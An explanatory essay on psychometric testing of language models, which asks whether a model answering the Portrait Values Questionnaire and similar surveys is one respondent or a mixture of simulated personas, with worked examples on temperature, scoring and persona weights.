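# Is a language model one survey respondent or a population of simulated respondents?

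## How a value survey is given to a language model, and what counts as one case

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is a survey that psychologists use to find out what is important to people. Respondents read short descriptions of other people and say how much each one resembles them. One description is: "Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people." A respondent who ticks "very much like me" reveals something about her own wish for success without being asked about her values directly. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given similar questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and published the scores as the model's values, but they disagree about whose answers those are.

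The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built the PVQ on his theory that people everywhere recognise ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Universalism means concern for all people and for nature, benevolence means concern for the people one sees often, and self-direction means independence in thought and action. The item about success measures achievement. Respondents judge how similar the person in the portrait is to them. Schwartz explains in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) that asking how similar they are to the person might make them think about all their other characteristics. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the versions in use. The 21-item and 40-item versions measure the ten values,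 and a revised 57-item version can also divide them into 19 narrower ones. Studies of language models use all three versions.

Every portrait comes with six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Four of the six express some degree of likeness, because pretests showed that people use that side of the scale more. Researchers usually code "very much like me" as 6, but GESIS, a German social-science institute, documents the 21-item version with that answer coded as 1. Anyone comparing two published tables therefore has to check which coding each one uses.

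### From prompt to score

To give the success item to a model, a researcher has to turn the form into text. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, stayed close to the printed instructions. They told the model to rate how much each described person "is like you", from 1 to 6, and added "without elaborating on your reasoning" so that it would return only numbers. The same prompt then listed all 57 items of the revised questionnaire. Other researchers send each item by itself. The difference matters because a model's answer depends on its context, which is all the text that precedes the answer. When a model rates all 57 items in one response, that context includes its own ratings of earlier items.

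The model does not tick a box. For every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) it computes the probability that this token comes next, given the context. For the success item only the tokens 1 to 6 are of interest. The researcher can take the likeliest of them, which is known as greedy decoding, or let the software draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw: the software raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they again add up to one. At temperature 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Below 1 the likelier answers gain at the expense of the others, and as T approaches 0 the likeliest takes everything, which is why "temperature 0" serves as another name for greedy decoding. With invented probabilities for the success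 item, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not like me at all) | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 4 | 38% | 46% | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 6 (very much like me) | 5% | 3% | 0% |

The model and the context are the same in all three columns. Repeating the item a hundred times at temperature 1 should produce a few answers at either end of the scale, while doing so at temperature 0 produces a hundred 4s. Some of the spread among repeated answers therefore depends on the temperature the experimenter chooses. The company that runs the model makes that choice when a study leaves the setting at its default, as Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*.

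Models also decline to answer, or answer with something other than a number. Shao and colleagues gave nine models seven questionnaires (the PVQ was not among them), sending each item as a separate request. If the reply was empty, a refusal or otherwise unusable, they sent the item again. They kept the first valid answer and counted the item as unanswered after five failed attempts. The scores can therefore include answers that a model gave only after repeated requests, though few interviewers would ask a person the same question five times. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, avoided the problem by labelling the six answers A to F and recording the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability.

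The last step turns ratings into value scores. The scorer averages the items that belong to one value, then subtracts the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire. This subtraction, called centring, is used because some people call nearly everything important while others keep to the middle of the scale, and because, on Schwartz's account, the trade-off between values guides behaviour. Someone who averages 4.0 on the achievement items and 4.4 on all items gets −0.4 for achievement, which means that success matters less to her than the questionnaire's other goals do on average. *AI and My Values* (2026) applies the rule to human participants, and Rozen and colleagues applied it to models.

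### Who "you" is

A human respondent can easily understand the question "How much like you is this person?" For a language model, what "you" refers to depends on its training. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, divides this training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of books, articles and web pages. A model with only this training is a base model, and it has learned to continue text. Post-training then uses smaller sets of human-annotated examples and feedback on the model's outputs to adapt it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant.

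A base model given only a PVQ question has no fixed character to answer as. It continues a document, and "you" is whoever the document seems to address. Kovač and colleagues therefore gave base models a transcript headed as a conversation with a named character, and the model wrote that character's lines. They could instruct post-trained models directly, for example with "You are Gandalf". When nobody asks for a character, a chat model answers as the default assistant, the helpful character its post-training produced. A persona is a character or described person whose answers the model gives because the prompt requests them or the context elicits them.

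### Five ways to fill the table

Each rating in a human value survey belongs to a person, an item and an occasion. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) draws on a survey of 959 Americans and 57 items, which makes 54,663 ratings from a single occasion. Other surveys add a second occasion. Schwartz describes two groups of students who filled in the PVQ twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany. The unit of analysis in such studies, meaning what counts as one case, is clearly the person. People exist before the survey reaches them, each fills in one row, and a student who comes back after six weeks is still the same student. Schwartz's value scales avoid naming any context because he takes basic values to hold across contexts, at work as much as at home. A language model, however, always answers in some context, even if only the one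 the prompt supplies.

A value survey given to a language model produces a table like the one from a human survey, with a column for each item and a rating in each cell. In a human study, each row is a participant and N is the number of participants. Rozen and colleagues use N for the number of times they presented the questionnaire, and explain that the difference between one presentation and the next "could be different personas, names, temperature sampling etc." There are at least five ways to produce these rows, and what a row represents depends on the method.

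The simplest method is to run one prompt repeatedly. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) gave models the 40-item PVQ at temperature 0.7 and repeated each prompt 100 times. Each row of data is then one questionnaire completed in a fresh context, and rows from the same prompt differ only because of random sampling. Temperature 0 removes that randomness. Rozen and colleagues also ran their basic prompt 300 times at that setting, half with portraits of men and half with portraits of women, which in principle gives two distinct rows and 298 copies.

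A researcher can instead change the wording or the order of the answers while keeping the meaning. *GYROval* (2026), which surveys value tests for models, describes one called Value Portrait that uses six versions of its prompt, made from three templates with the answers in two orders, all at temperature 0. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses two prompt versions for the 40-item and 21-item PVQ. In this design, each row of data is one version of the prompt. Both studies average over the versions and report one line per model.

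Kovač and colleagues varied the conversation that came before the questionnaire. They had a second copy of the model play a human user, who opened by asking for a joke, a poem, a grammar check or the significance of the Battle of Hastings, or by playing the chess move 1. e4. After a short exchange, the user's next message was a PVQ item. They presented each of the 40 items separately after the same conversation, so that no rating could influence another. One case in this design is a conversation and the 40 ratings that followed it. This manipulation would seem pointless with people, because questionnaires for humans are designed on the assumption that a chat about chess won't change a person's values.

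A row can also be a persona. Kovač and colleagues used 60 characters from Tolkien and 50 famous people, including Marilyn Monroe and the Dalai Lama. Rozen and colleagues used less detailed personas, made from 300 combinations of a title and a surname, or from a random age, gender, occupation and hobby. They also had models write personas of two or three sentences and then answer as those people. In another condition, they told the model to answer as a person with a given commitment, such as obeying all rules and laws. The model may therefore have read a great deal about the persona in one row, such as Gandalf, and have only a title and surname for the persona in another.

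Finally, each row can be a whole model. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, analysed the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires. This design looks most like a human sample, since separate systems take the place of separate people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put every item to 106 models under each of its contexts and computed a ten-value score for each pairing of model and context, so each row is one pairing.

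Most studies combine several of these, so the number of cases depends on what counts as one case. In the Tolkien experiment, each model (all of them now long superseded) answered 40 items as each of 60 characters after conversations on 5 topics, and the researchers repeated the procedure with 5 random seeds, making the random choices afresh each time. The data for each model can be counted as 60,000 answers, 1,500 completed questionnaires, 300 pairings of character and topic, 60 characters, or one model. Software will compute an average and a variance over any of these.

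A researcher also has to decide what counts as one respondent before scoring the answers, because centring subtracts each respondent's own average rating. Rozen and colleagues averaged the ratings within one conversation. Kovač and colleagues refer to a "per-participant" mean, a term that would need no explanation in a human study but does need one when a language model answers the survey.

A respondent is whatever a set of survey answers is attributed to, and it is unsettled what that should be when a language model gives the answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) says it is unclear whether a model is an individual or a population, but treats it as an individual to stay consistent with how researchers usually give such tests to models. Ye and colleagues find both treatments in the literature, though the population view is sometimes only implicit in the statistics.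 On one view, a model with post-training is a single respondent, the default assistant. Runs, wordings and conversations are then repeated measurements of it, and the Tolkien table contains one respondent answering as 60 personas. On a second view, the model is a population of simulated respondents and each persona is a separate case, so the table is a sample of 60. On a third, the table contains no respondents, because nothing behind the ratings has the stable priorities that the questionnaire was built to measure.

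## The case for treating a model as one respondent

A chatbot company answers millions of users with one set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's next-token probabilities, and it has trained those weights towards one character, the default assistant. People who treat a model as one respondent therefore argue that if it usually rates helping others above getting rich, whoever asks, this is a fact about a single system. On this view, a researcher can profile the model much as a psychologist profiles a person.

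A model can be treated as one respondent without assuming that it has feelings or a biography. Ye and colleagues, whose review treats models as the measured subjects, use words like "value" and "personality" for systematic patterns in a model's output, without claiming that a psychological state underlies them. The view is then an empirical claim that such patterns exist and belong to the system more than to the prompt. Ye and colleagues concede that models' sensitivity to prompts and context "strains core psychometric assumptions such as trait stability".

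### GPT-3 as a participant

Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, asked what sort of person OpenAI's GPT-3 would be. They gave it the 60-item HEXACO personality questionnaire and the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, and asked its age and gender. They sent each item as a separate request, 100 times at each of ten temperatures and once at temperature 0. GPT-3's stated age averaged 27.5, and it answered "female" about two thirds of the time.

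GPT-3's answers shifted with temperature. The age it gave was 33 at temperature 0 and averaged under 26 at temperature 1, while its rating of the importance of power fell from 6.0 at temperature 0.1 to 4.6 at temperature 1, on a scale that ends at 6. Miotto and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may be a single test subject at any given temperature, with different response types at different temperatures. But the power rating could fall even if the test subject stayed the same. If the most likely rating is already 6, a higher temperature makes lower ratings more likely and so reduces the average.

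GPT-3 also rated nearly every value as important. Benevolence, security and self-direction all averaged above 5.8, and tradition averaged 5.1. Miotto and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine someone who cares that much about tradition and conformity and also about self-direction and stimulation. They then repeated the survey with a "response memory", so that each new prompt included the earlier items and GPT-3's answers. Tradition and security both dropped to 2.7, self-direction stayed at 5.4, and values that Schwartz's theory groups together now received similar scores.

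### One profile per model

Shao and colleagues applied the same approach to nine newer models in April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They gave each model all 157 items five times in English and five times in Chinese. They told it to answer "as the current AI model from your usual stable tendencies", not to role-play, and to reply N/A where an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. They were therefore asking each model to answer as the kind of respondent that the one-respondent view assumes it is.

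The nine models had broadly similar profiles, with high scores for fairness, agreeableness and conscientiousness and low scores for social dominance and sadistic impulse, but they differed enough for a program to tell them apart. Shao and colleagues trained classifiers on four of the five runs and had them identify the model behind each questionnaire in the fifth. Using only the item answers, the classifiers were right 81 to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on the other did worse but still reached 73 to 78% at best. This is good evidence for treating a model as one respondent, because the models' answers have recognisable patterns that persist across runs and even across languages.

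The study also compares each model with people, though only on the five traits of one personality questionnaire. The human data come from an online test with just over a million records. Shao and colleagues kept the 603,322 records that had valid answers to all 50 items and came from an IP address with only one submission. They averaged each model's ten administrations into one score per trait, subtracted the human mean and divided by the human standard deviation. A model that scores +1 on conscientiousness is therefore one standard deviation above the average person, and is treated like one more participant. The models mostly scored above people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, with the largest gaps on conscientiousness and emotional stability. The model and human distributions overlapped most on extraversion.

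Shao and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, and do not assume that the questionnaire measures the same thing in people and in models. A more basic problem is that the people in the sample answered every item, while the models left 22% of the conscientiousness items and 25% of the extraversion items without a usable answer after up to five attempts. A model's score is the average of its usable answers. Kimi-K2 failed to answer 34% of all items in English and 6% in Chinese. Averaging the two languages gives it one position among the 603,322, but hides how differently it behaved in each.

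To check the effect of wording, Shao and colleagues ran a second prompt about two months after the first. Some scores changed, but much of each model's profile stayed the same. However, the second prompt differed from the first by only a few phrases and also asked for the model's usual stable tendencies. An update to a model between the two runs could also have caused some of the changes. They conclude that the profiles depend on context and may change with new versions.

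### Choices that fit one ranking

A set of choices can contradict itself in a way that a list of trait scores can't. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They asked 23 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, to choose the event they would prefer from a pair. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

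They then fitted one utility function to each model. Every outcome gets a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose that x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2 and both variances are 0.5. The model should then choose x about 79% of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's answers behave as though they came from a single ranking.

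Larger models had increasingly consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, across several phrasings of the question, and between prompts with and without software-engineering text before the question. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

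The low cycle rate rules out random answering, but it less clearly shows a single respondent, because every choice came from a separate query. The variance in the formula could be one chooser's wavering or disagreement among many choosers with fixed utilities, and the predicted probabilities would be the same. The models' decisiveness is better evidence. If a model picks the same outcome in nearly every sample and in both orders, any crowd of simulated respondents behind those answers must be nearly unanimous. This holds only for prompts that name no persona.

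Some choices depended on the order of the options. Given $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and point out that utilities fit better when they average the two orders. But averaging would also cancel a simple bias towards the letter A. Their example is more persuasive, because the order effect, whatever its cause, disappeared when the options differed enough in value. GPT-4o took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000.

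### Consistency in models and in people

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, asked models and people the same kinds of questions. They used GPT-4 to help write more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. They then checked whether a model took the same side when they paraphrased a question, translated it, asked for an open-ended answer, or asked a related question on the same topic. For comparison, 84 people answered related questions and 81 answered paraphrases, all in English and on controversial American topics.

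Moore and colleagues score inconsistency as 0 when the answers always have the same distribution, and about 0.46 when a respondent completely reverses between two options. On related questions, people averaged 0.29 and the chat version of Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, averaged 0.19. Like people, Llama 3 was more consistent on some topics than others, scoring about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. The researchers conclude that large models are at least as consistent as their human participants.

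The comparison probably overstates the models' consistency relative to people's, because Moore and colleagues used a model's probabilities for each answer, while a person could only say yes or no. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% on every question scores a perfect 0, but a person who leans the same way will say yes to some questions and no to others, and so look inconsistent.

A second result complicates the one-respondent view. The base version of Llama 3, which has no assistant character, was more consistent than the chat version, averaging 0.12. Either consistent answers don't require a trained character, or the base model scored well because it was about equally undecided on everything. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for having a value but don't claim it is sufficient.

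### People vary too

The usual objection to the one-respondent view is that a model's value scores change with its context, sometimes after a conversation unrelated to values. The best answer is that people's scores change too, and psychologists still treat each of them as one person. William Fleeson argued in 2001 that a personality trait is a distribution of momentary states. An extravert is quiet on many occasions, and her trait consists of how often she is talkative and how talkative she is on average.

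In 1992, the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that people mostly don't have a finished opinion ready for each survey question. In their view, people answer from a sample of considerations, the thoughts about the issue that happen to be on their minds, so changing the preceding question can change the same person's answer.

Both ideas apply fairly easily to models. The context corresponds to the occasion, or to whatever brings some considerations to mind, and the respondent is the system whose answers have a characteristic distribution across contexts. Moore and colleagues provide some further evidence, since their participants' answers also varied between related questions.

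The defence does make the view harder to test, because researchers have to specify which contexts the distribution covers. Researchers studying a person can sample from an ordinary week, which happens whether or not a psychologist is watching. The closest equivalent for a model is the conversations its users start. Researchers learn very little about how a model's answers vary across those conversations by giving it the same prompt five times.

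### What would join a model's answers

A person's answers vary, but they are connected by more than an average. She remembers on Wednesday what she said on Tuesday. If a friend talks her out of an opinion on the train, she no longer holds it when she gets to work. She also has to live with what she has said and done, which other people remember too. Each of her states is part of the same life and affects later ones.

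A model's weights are the obvious candidate for what makes it one respondent, because they are identical in every conversation until the company changes them. No brain stays that constant. But the weights produce far more than the default assistant's answers. Mazeika and colleagues also used Llama 3.3 to simulate politicians, with prompts that began with lines like "You are Joe Biden". The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's and at only 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. If shared weights were enough to make one respondent, the simulated Sanders and Trump would count as the same respondent despite that low correlation.

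A defender can reply that a human actor could also answer the questionnaire as Trump and would still be one person. That is true, but the actor has her own opinions and life between performances. In a model, only the default assistant could be the equivalent of the actor. The case for one respondent therefore has to rest on the assistant rather than the weights, and it is only as strong as the evidence that the assistant stays the same across contexts.

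Memory is the other candidate, and Miotto and colleagues' experiment shows its effect. In their first design, the fortieth answer to one item and the fortieth answer to the next came from unrelated requests, so there was no reason to expect scores on different values to correlate at any given temperature, and the correlations were low. When the prompt contained the earlier answers, the correlations became much stronger, although they still looked little like those in human data. The profile also changed. At temperature 0, where sampling plays no part, the security score fell from 6 to 3.

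Memory connected GPT-3's answers only within a single questionnaire, and only because the experimenters put it in the prompt. The next run started without it. A single completed questionnaire resembled one person's answers more than the average over hundreds of separate requests did, which counts against treating GPT-3 as a whole as the respondent.

The newer models may need less help. Shao and colleagues also sent each item separately, with no memory of earlier answers, and their classifiers still recognised the models. But recognising a profile is easier than showing that it is coherent, and GPT-3's tendency to rate everything as important would also have been easy to recognise.

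### Models as the sample

Researchers can also count each model as one case and get more cases by testing more models. Ten models give ten cases, however often each one fills in the questionnaire. Extra runs only make each model's score more precise.

Shao and colleagues use this design to compare the three models from Chinese companies with the six from elsewhere. They average each model's runs, then calculate what share of the 84 possible splits of the nine models into groups of three and six give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/84, or about 0.012. They test 20 dimensions and correct for that number, so at least five dimensions would have to reach the minimum before a p-value that small counted as significant. With nine models the test can detect very little, and they call the comparison exploratory.

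Another analysis in the same study uses up to 90 scores per dimension, one for each model, language and run, and finds differences between models on 19 of the 20 dimensions. The two analyses are compatible because the larger one tests whether these nine systems differ from one another. Repeated runs help to answer that question, but a claim about Chinese models in general needs data from more Chinese models.

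Treating each model as one respondent suits questions about how models differ. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, plot each model's coherence against its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to find the trend across models. This design reveals much less about any one model. Among people, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes, but someone who speeds up usually makes more. Similarly, models with high benevolence scores may tend to have low power scores even if no single model's power score falls in the contexts where its benevolence score rises. Only measuring the same model repeatedly in different contexts could show whether it does.

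Ten models may also be fewer than ten independent cases. Mazeika and colleagues list more than a dozen chat models from Alibaba's Qwen series. They also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. Counting one case per company would not solve the problem, because models from the same company can differ. In Shao and colleagues' data, the profiles of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are nearly the same, but those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are clearly different.

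## The case for treating a model as a population of simulated respondents

The simulated Bernie Sanders and the simulated Donald Trump came from the same weights and agreed on very little. Researchers who treat a model as a population think this range of views is normal for a model. Its training text comes from a huge number of people who disagree with one another, and it predicts that text better if it can infer who is likely to be writing. On this view, the default assistant is one of many simulated people who could answer a questionnaire, and the prompt strongly influences which one does.

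Language models are trained on documents, without direct access to the minds of the people who wrote them. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can still infer what sort of person probably wrote the text in its context, including some of that person's beliefs and goals, and that this inference shapes the text it generates next. For example, if a letter opens with a complaint about property taxes, the model will probably continue it with opinions that suit its writer.

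*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to a player in the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a model told to think of an object gives replies that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object. Each reply rules out some of the objects that were still possible. Shanahan and his colleagues think the model plays characters in the same way, never committing to any one of the many characters that fit the conversation so far. They add that they don't mean the characters are explicitly represented inside the model.

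In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Lisa Argyle and colleagues argue that GPT-3 contains many biases, each belonging to some group of people, and that researchers can use them to simulate human samples. In their method, silicon sampling, they give the model a first-person backstory with demographic details, collect its answer, and repeat this for a whole virtual population. They call the match between the model's patterns of answers and those of real groups algorithmic fidelity. Their claim about human samples can fail even if the other two claims are true, just as a novelist can invent sixty convincing characters whose votes wouldn't predict an election.

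### The mixture

All three claims share an idea that fits in one line:

P(a | c) = Σₖ P(k | c) × P(a | k, c)

Here a is an answer, such as a 6 on the success item, c is the context, and k indexes the personas. P(k | c) is the weight of persona k, which is its probability given the context. P(a | k, c) is the probability that this persona gives this answer in this context. The formula multiplies these two probabilities for each persona and adds up the results. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a Berkeley dissertation, uses the same formula with an integral instead of a sum, which suits people who differ by degrees.

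Suppose only two personas are possible: a striver, with a weight of 0.3, who answers 6 on the success item 60% of the time, and a carer, with a weight of 0.7, who does so 5% of the time. The model should then answer 6 in 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5% of runs. If a different opening conversation raises the striver's weight to 0.6, the figure becomes 38%, even though each persona still answers 6 at the same rate as before.

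The weight a model gives each group's views reflects its training data, to which some groups contributed far more text than others. Silicon sampling replaces these weights with the proportions of a real population. The researcher describes personas to the model in those proportions and averages its answers.

No single answer can show that the formula is wrong. As with Mazeika and colleagues' utilities, one wavering respondent and a divided crowd would produce the same probabilities. The last term also lets the context change a persona's answers, and if the context can change them without limit, the personas explain nothing. The view is substantive only if each persona answers in roughly the same way across many items and contexts.

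### Superposed perspectives

The group behind the Tolkien experiment had earlier argued against treating a model as an individual. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) borrow the term "superposition" from quantum mechanics, where measuring a particle that is in several states at once leaves it in one of them. They compare prompting a model to taking that measurement. They define a perspective as a context from which a model has to simulate behaviour, and argue that any use of a model induces one, since even the choice of language affects the cultural values the model expresses.

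They distinguish this from the population metaphor, in which a prompt selects one personality from many. A perspective doesn't have to be a personality, because a model can also imitate a log file produced by an automatic process or software written by thousands of people. This makes the proposal broader than the mixture of personas, and perhaps more accurate. It is also less useful for scoring a questionnaire, because a log file has no priorities to measure.

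Kovač and colleagues tested the idea on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, using contexts unrelated to values. In one experiment, they placed a PVQ item after a short simulated conversation about one of five topics, such as chess or jokes, which they reused in the Tolkien experiment. In another, they placed the item in a chat, a configuration file, or Python, C++ or LaTeX code. In a third, they placed it after the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article about classical music, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz, reggae or gospel.

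Conversation topics and text formats each had a statistically significant effect on all ten values, and the music paragraphs affected every value except power. Kovač and colleagues measured the shifts with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest shift was 5.86, for power in chat compared with C++. The largest in the human studies they collected was 0.53, both for the change in conformity between the ages of 20 and 28 and for the change in benevolence after people read a text designed to increase it.

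Kovač and colleagues collected 50 observations in each context by presenting the six answer options in 50 arrangements. They asked every item separately and took the model's likeliest answer, so the variation within a context came from the arrangement. Shuffling the options was a sensible precaution against a bias towards the letter A, but they also treat the arrangements as the counterpart of human participants. They call this analogy imperfect but sound, and their statistics depend on it.

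Their significance test, an analysis of variance, compares the differences between contexts with the spread inside each context, which comes from shuffling the options. A significant result means that the topic moved the score by more than shuffling would explain. It doesn't estimate how much the shift would vary among simulated people, because the experiment had no sample of them, and more shuffling doesn't add to the five topics tested. Six options have only 720 possible orders, so a researcher could run them all and would then no longer need a significance test.

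The comparison with human effect sizes has the same problem. Suppose a score moves by half a point on the six-point scale. If people differ with a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.5. If shuffling the options moves a model's score with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same half point gives a d of 5. A d of 5.86 may therefore be due as much to the small effect of shuffling as to the size of the change in the value.

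Correlating the model's ten value scores in one context with its ten scores in another avoids dividing by that spread. Between chat and C++, the average correlation was 0.05, so the order of priorities in one barely predicted the order in the other. Between the grammar and joke conversations, it was 0.40. For people followed from age 20 to 28, it was 0.59. The music paragraphs changed the order much less, with no pair of genres correlating below 0.77, although nine of the ten values had shifted significantly.

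These results are good evidence that GPT-3.5 had no fixed profile. They are weaker evidence for a population, because the chat about jokes could have either raised the weight of a different persona or put the same assistant in a different mood. They also come from an older model. Shao and colleagues found in 2026 that nine newer models kept recognisable profiles in English and Chinese, but their study didn't place unrelated conversations before the items, so it didn't retest the 2023 result.

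### One persona per conversation

Answers to several items can test the mixture in a way that one answer can't. Suppose that each conversation has one persona, chosen at the start according to the weights, and that once the persona is fixed its answers to different items vary independently. The covariance between two items across conversations is then

Cov(a₁, a₂) = Σₖ P(k | c) × (m₁ₖ − m₁) × (m₂ₖ − m₂)

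where m₁ₖ is persona k's average answer to the first item and m₁ is the average over all personas. Any correlation between the items comes entirely from differences between personas.

Suppose the striver and the carer from the earlier example now have equal weights. The striver averages 5 on success and 2 on helping others, the carer averages 2 and 5, and each persona's answers have a variance of 1. Across conversations, each item has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 3.25, and the two items have a covariance of −2.25, which gives a correlation of −0.69. If a researcher instead asks every item in a fresh context, each answer comes from a newly drawn persona and the correlation disappears. The averages and variances stay the same, so you can't tell from a table that reports only those whether there were any personas.

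If the default assistant is a single respondent with settled priorities, repeated runs differ only by noise, and answers to different items should be only weakly correlated across runs, even within a conversation. A correlation that appears when items share a context and vanishes when they don't would therefore be evidence for a population of respondents. But a model that tends to repeat its last number also produces correlated answers, so it matters which answers rise and fall together. In a population like the human one, they should show the trade-offs of Schwartz's theory, with benevolence rising as power falls.

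This test, like any survey, cannot show whether the model picks a persona at the start or narrows the field answer by answer, because both lead to the same distribution of completed questionnaires. Shanahan and his colleagues use the game of twenty questions to argue that the model does not pick at the start, and that each answer changes the weights of the personas still in play. If the striver gives the success item a 5 half the time and the carer does so one time in twenty, a single 5 raises the striver's weight from 50% to 91%. The expected answer on helping then drops from 3.5 to about 2.3. Whether the model picks or narrows, a fresh context without the earlier answers returns the weights to their starting values, unless the researcher repeats a description of the persona there.

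GPT-3 showed roughly this pattern when Miotto and colleagues gave it a response memory, though the correlations that appeared were not the right sort.

### Which prompts produce human-like values

The prompts that Rozen and colleagues used listed all the items together, so a mixture ought to reveal its personas there. They compared the correlations among 19 values with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. To do so they drew a map for each dataset, placing values close together if they tend to rise together and far apart if they conflict. The human map is roughly a circle, with self-direction next to stimulation and opposite conformity. They then rotated each model's map to match the human one as closely as possible and added up the squared distances between the two positions of each value. Zero would be a perfect match. At temperature 0.7 the results were:

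| Model | No persona | Title and surname | Age, gender, job, hobby | Short description by the model | One stated commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
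| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Without a persona, every model did badly. Rozen and colleagues report that the runs either hardly differed or gave inconsistent answers to items about the same value, and they conclude that a model isn't an individual with coherent priorities. But these results also count against the simplest form of the population view, because three hundred runs of a chat model, with every item in a shared context, didn't produce anything like a human population until the researchers asked for one.

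The prompts with a stated commitment came closest to the human map for five of the six models, counting one tie. Each prompt mentioned only one value. That value got the highest score, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle scored nearly as high, and the values on the far side scored lowest. The scores roughly followed a sine wave around the circle for every model except Gemma 2 9B. So the models had learned which values go together, and could apply this to a person described by a single value.

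This does not necessarily make the population resemble a human one. Rozen and colleagues took the commitments from a list of 20, one for each of the theory's 19 values and one for animal welfare, so they had in effect spaced their personas evenly around the circle they hoped to find. The models could still have got the distances wrong. But few real people organise their lives around a single commitment, and the less tailored personas, with jobs and hobbies, often fitted much worse.

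### A description in every prompt

When all the items share a context, a model can make its later answers fit its earlier ones. Rozen and colleagues also gave two Llama models the items one after another and again got the best fit from stated commitments, but they do not make clear whether the earlier answers stayed in the context. In *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each of 104 personality items as a separate request at temperature 0, so only the persona description could connect the answers.

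They described 150 personas with four or five sentences each from a collection of invented characters, and another 1,000 with facts about real participants in a BBC personality survey, mainly demographic ones such as age, ethnic background, occupation, income and number of children. They checked whether items meant to measure the same trait gave consistent results, using Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the correlations among the items. Psychologists usually want an alpha of at least 0.70. GPT-4's answers reached 0.70 on all 13 scales with the invented characters, but on only four with the demographic personas. For GPT-3.5, the counts were 11 and three.

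The mixture account predicts the result for the invented characters, because a description repeated in every fresh context can keep the answers consistent. The failure with demographic descriptions also fits this account. Someone's age, job and income reveal little about how anxious or tidy she is, so a description made of such facts fits people with many different personalities. Even a perfect simulator could only answer for everyone who matches the description, and no single person's personality would link its answer about worrying to its answer about staying calm. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that demographics and personality are only weakly related. They still have good reason to call these answers poor signals of underlying traits, because a row of data that represents many people can't be scored as if it represented one.

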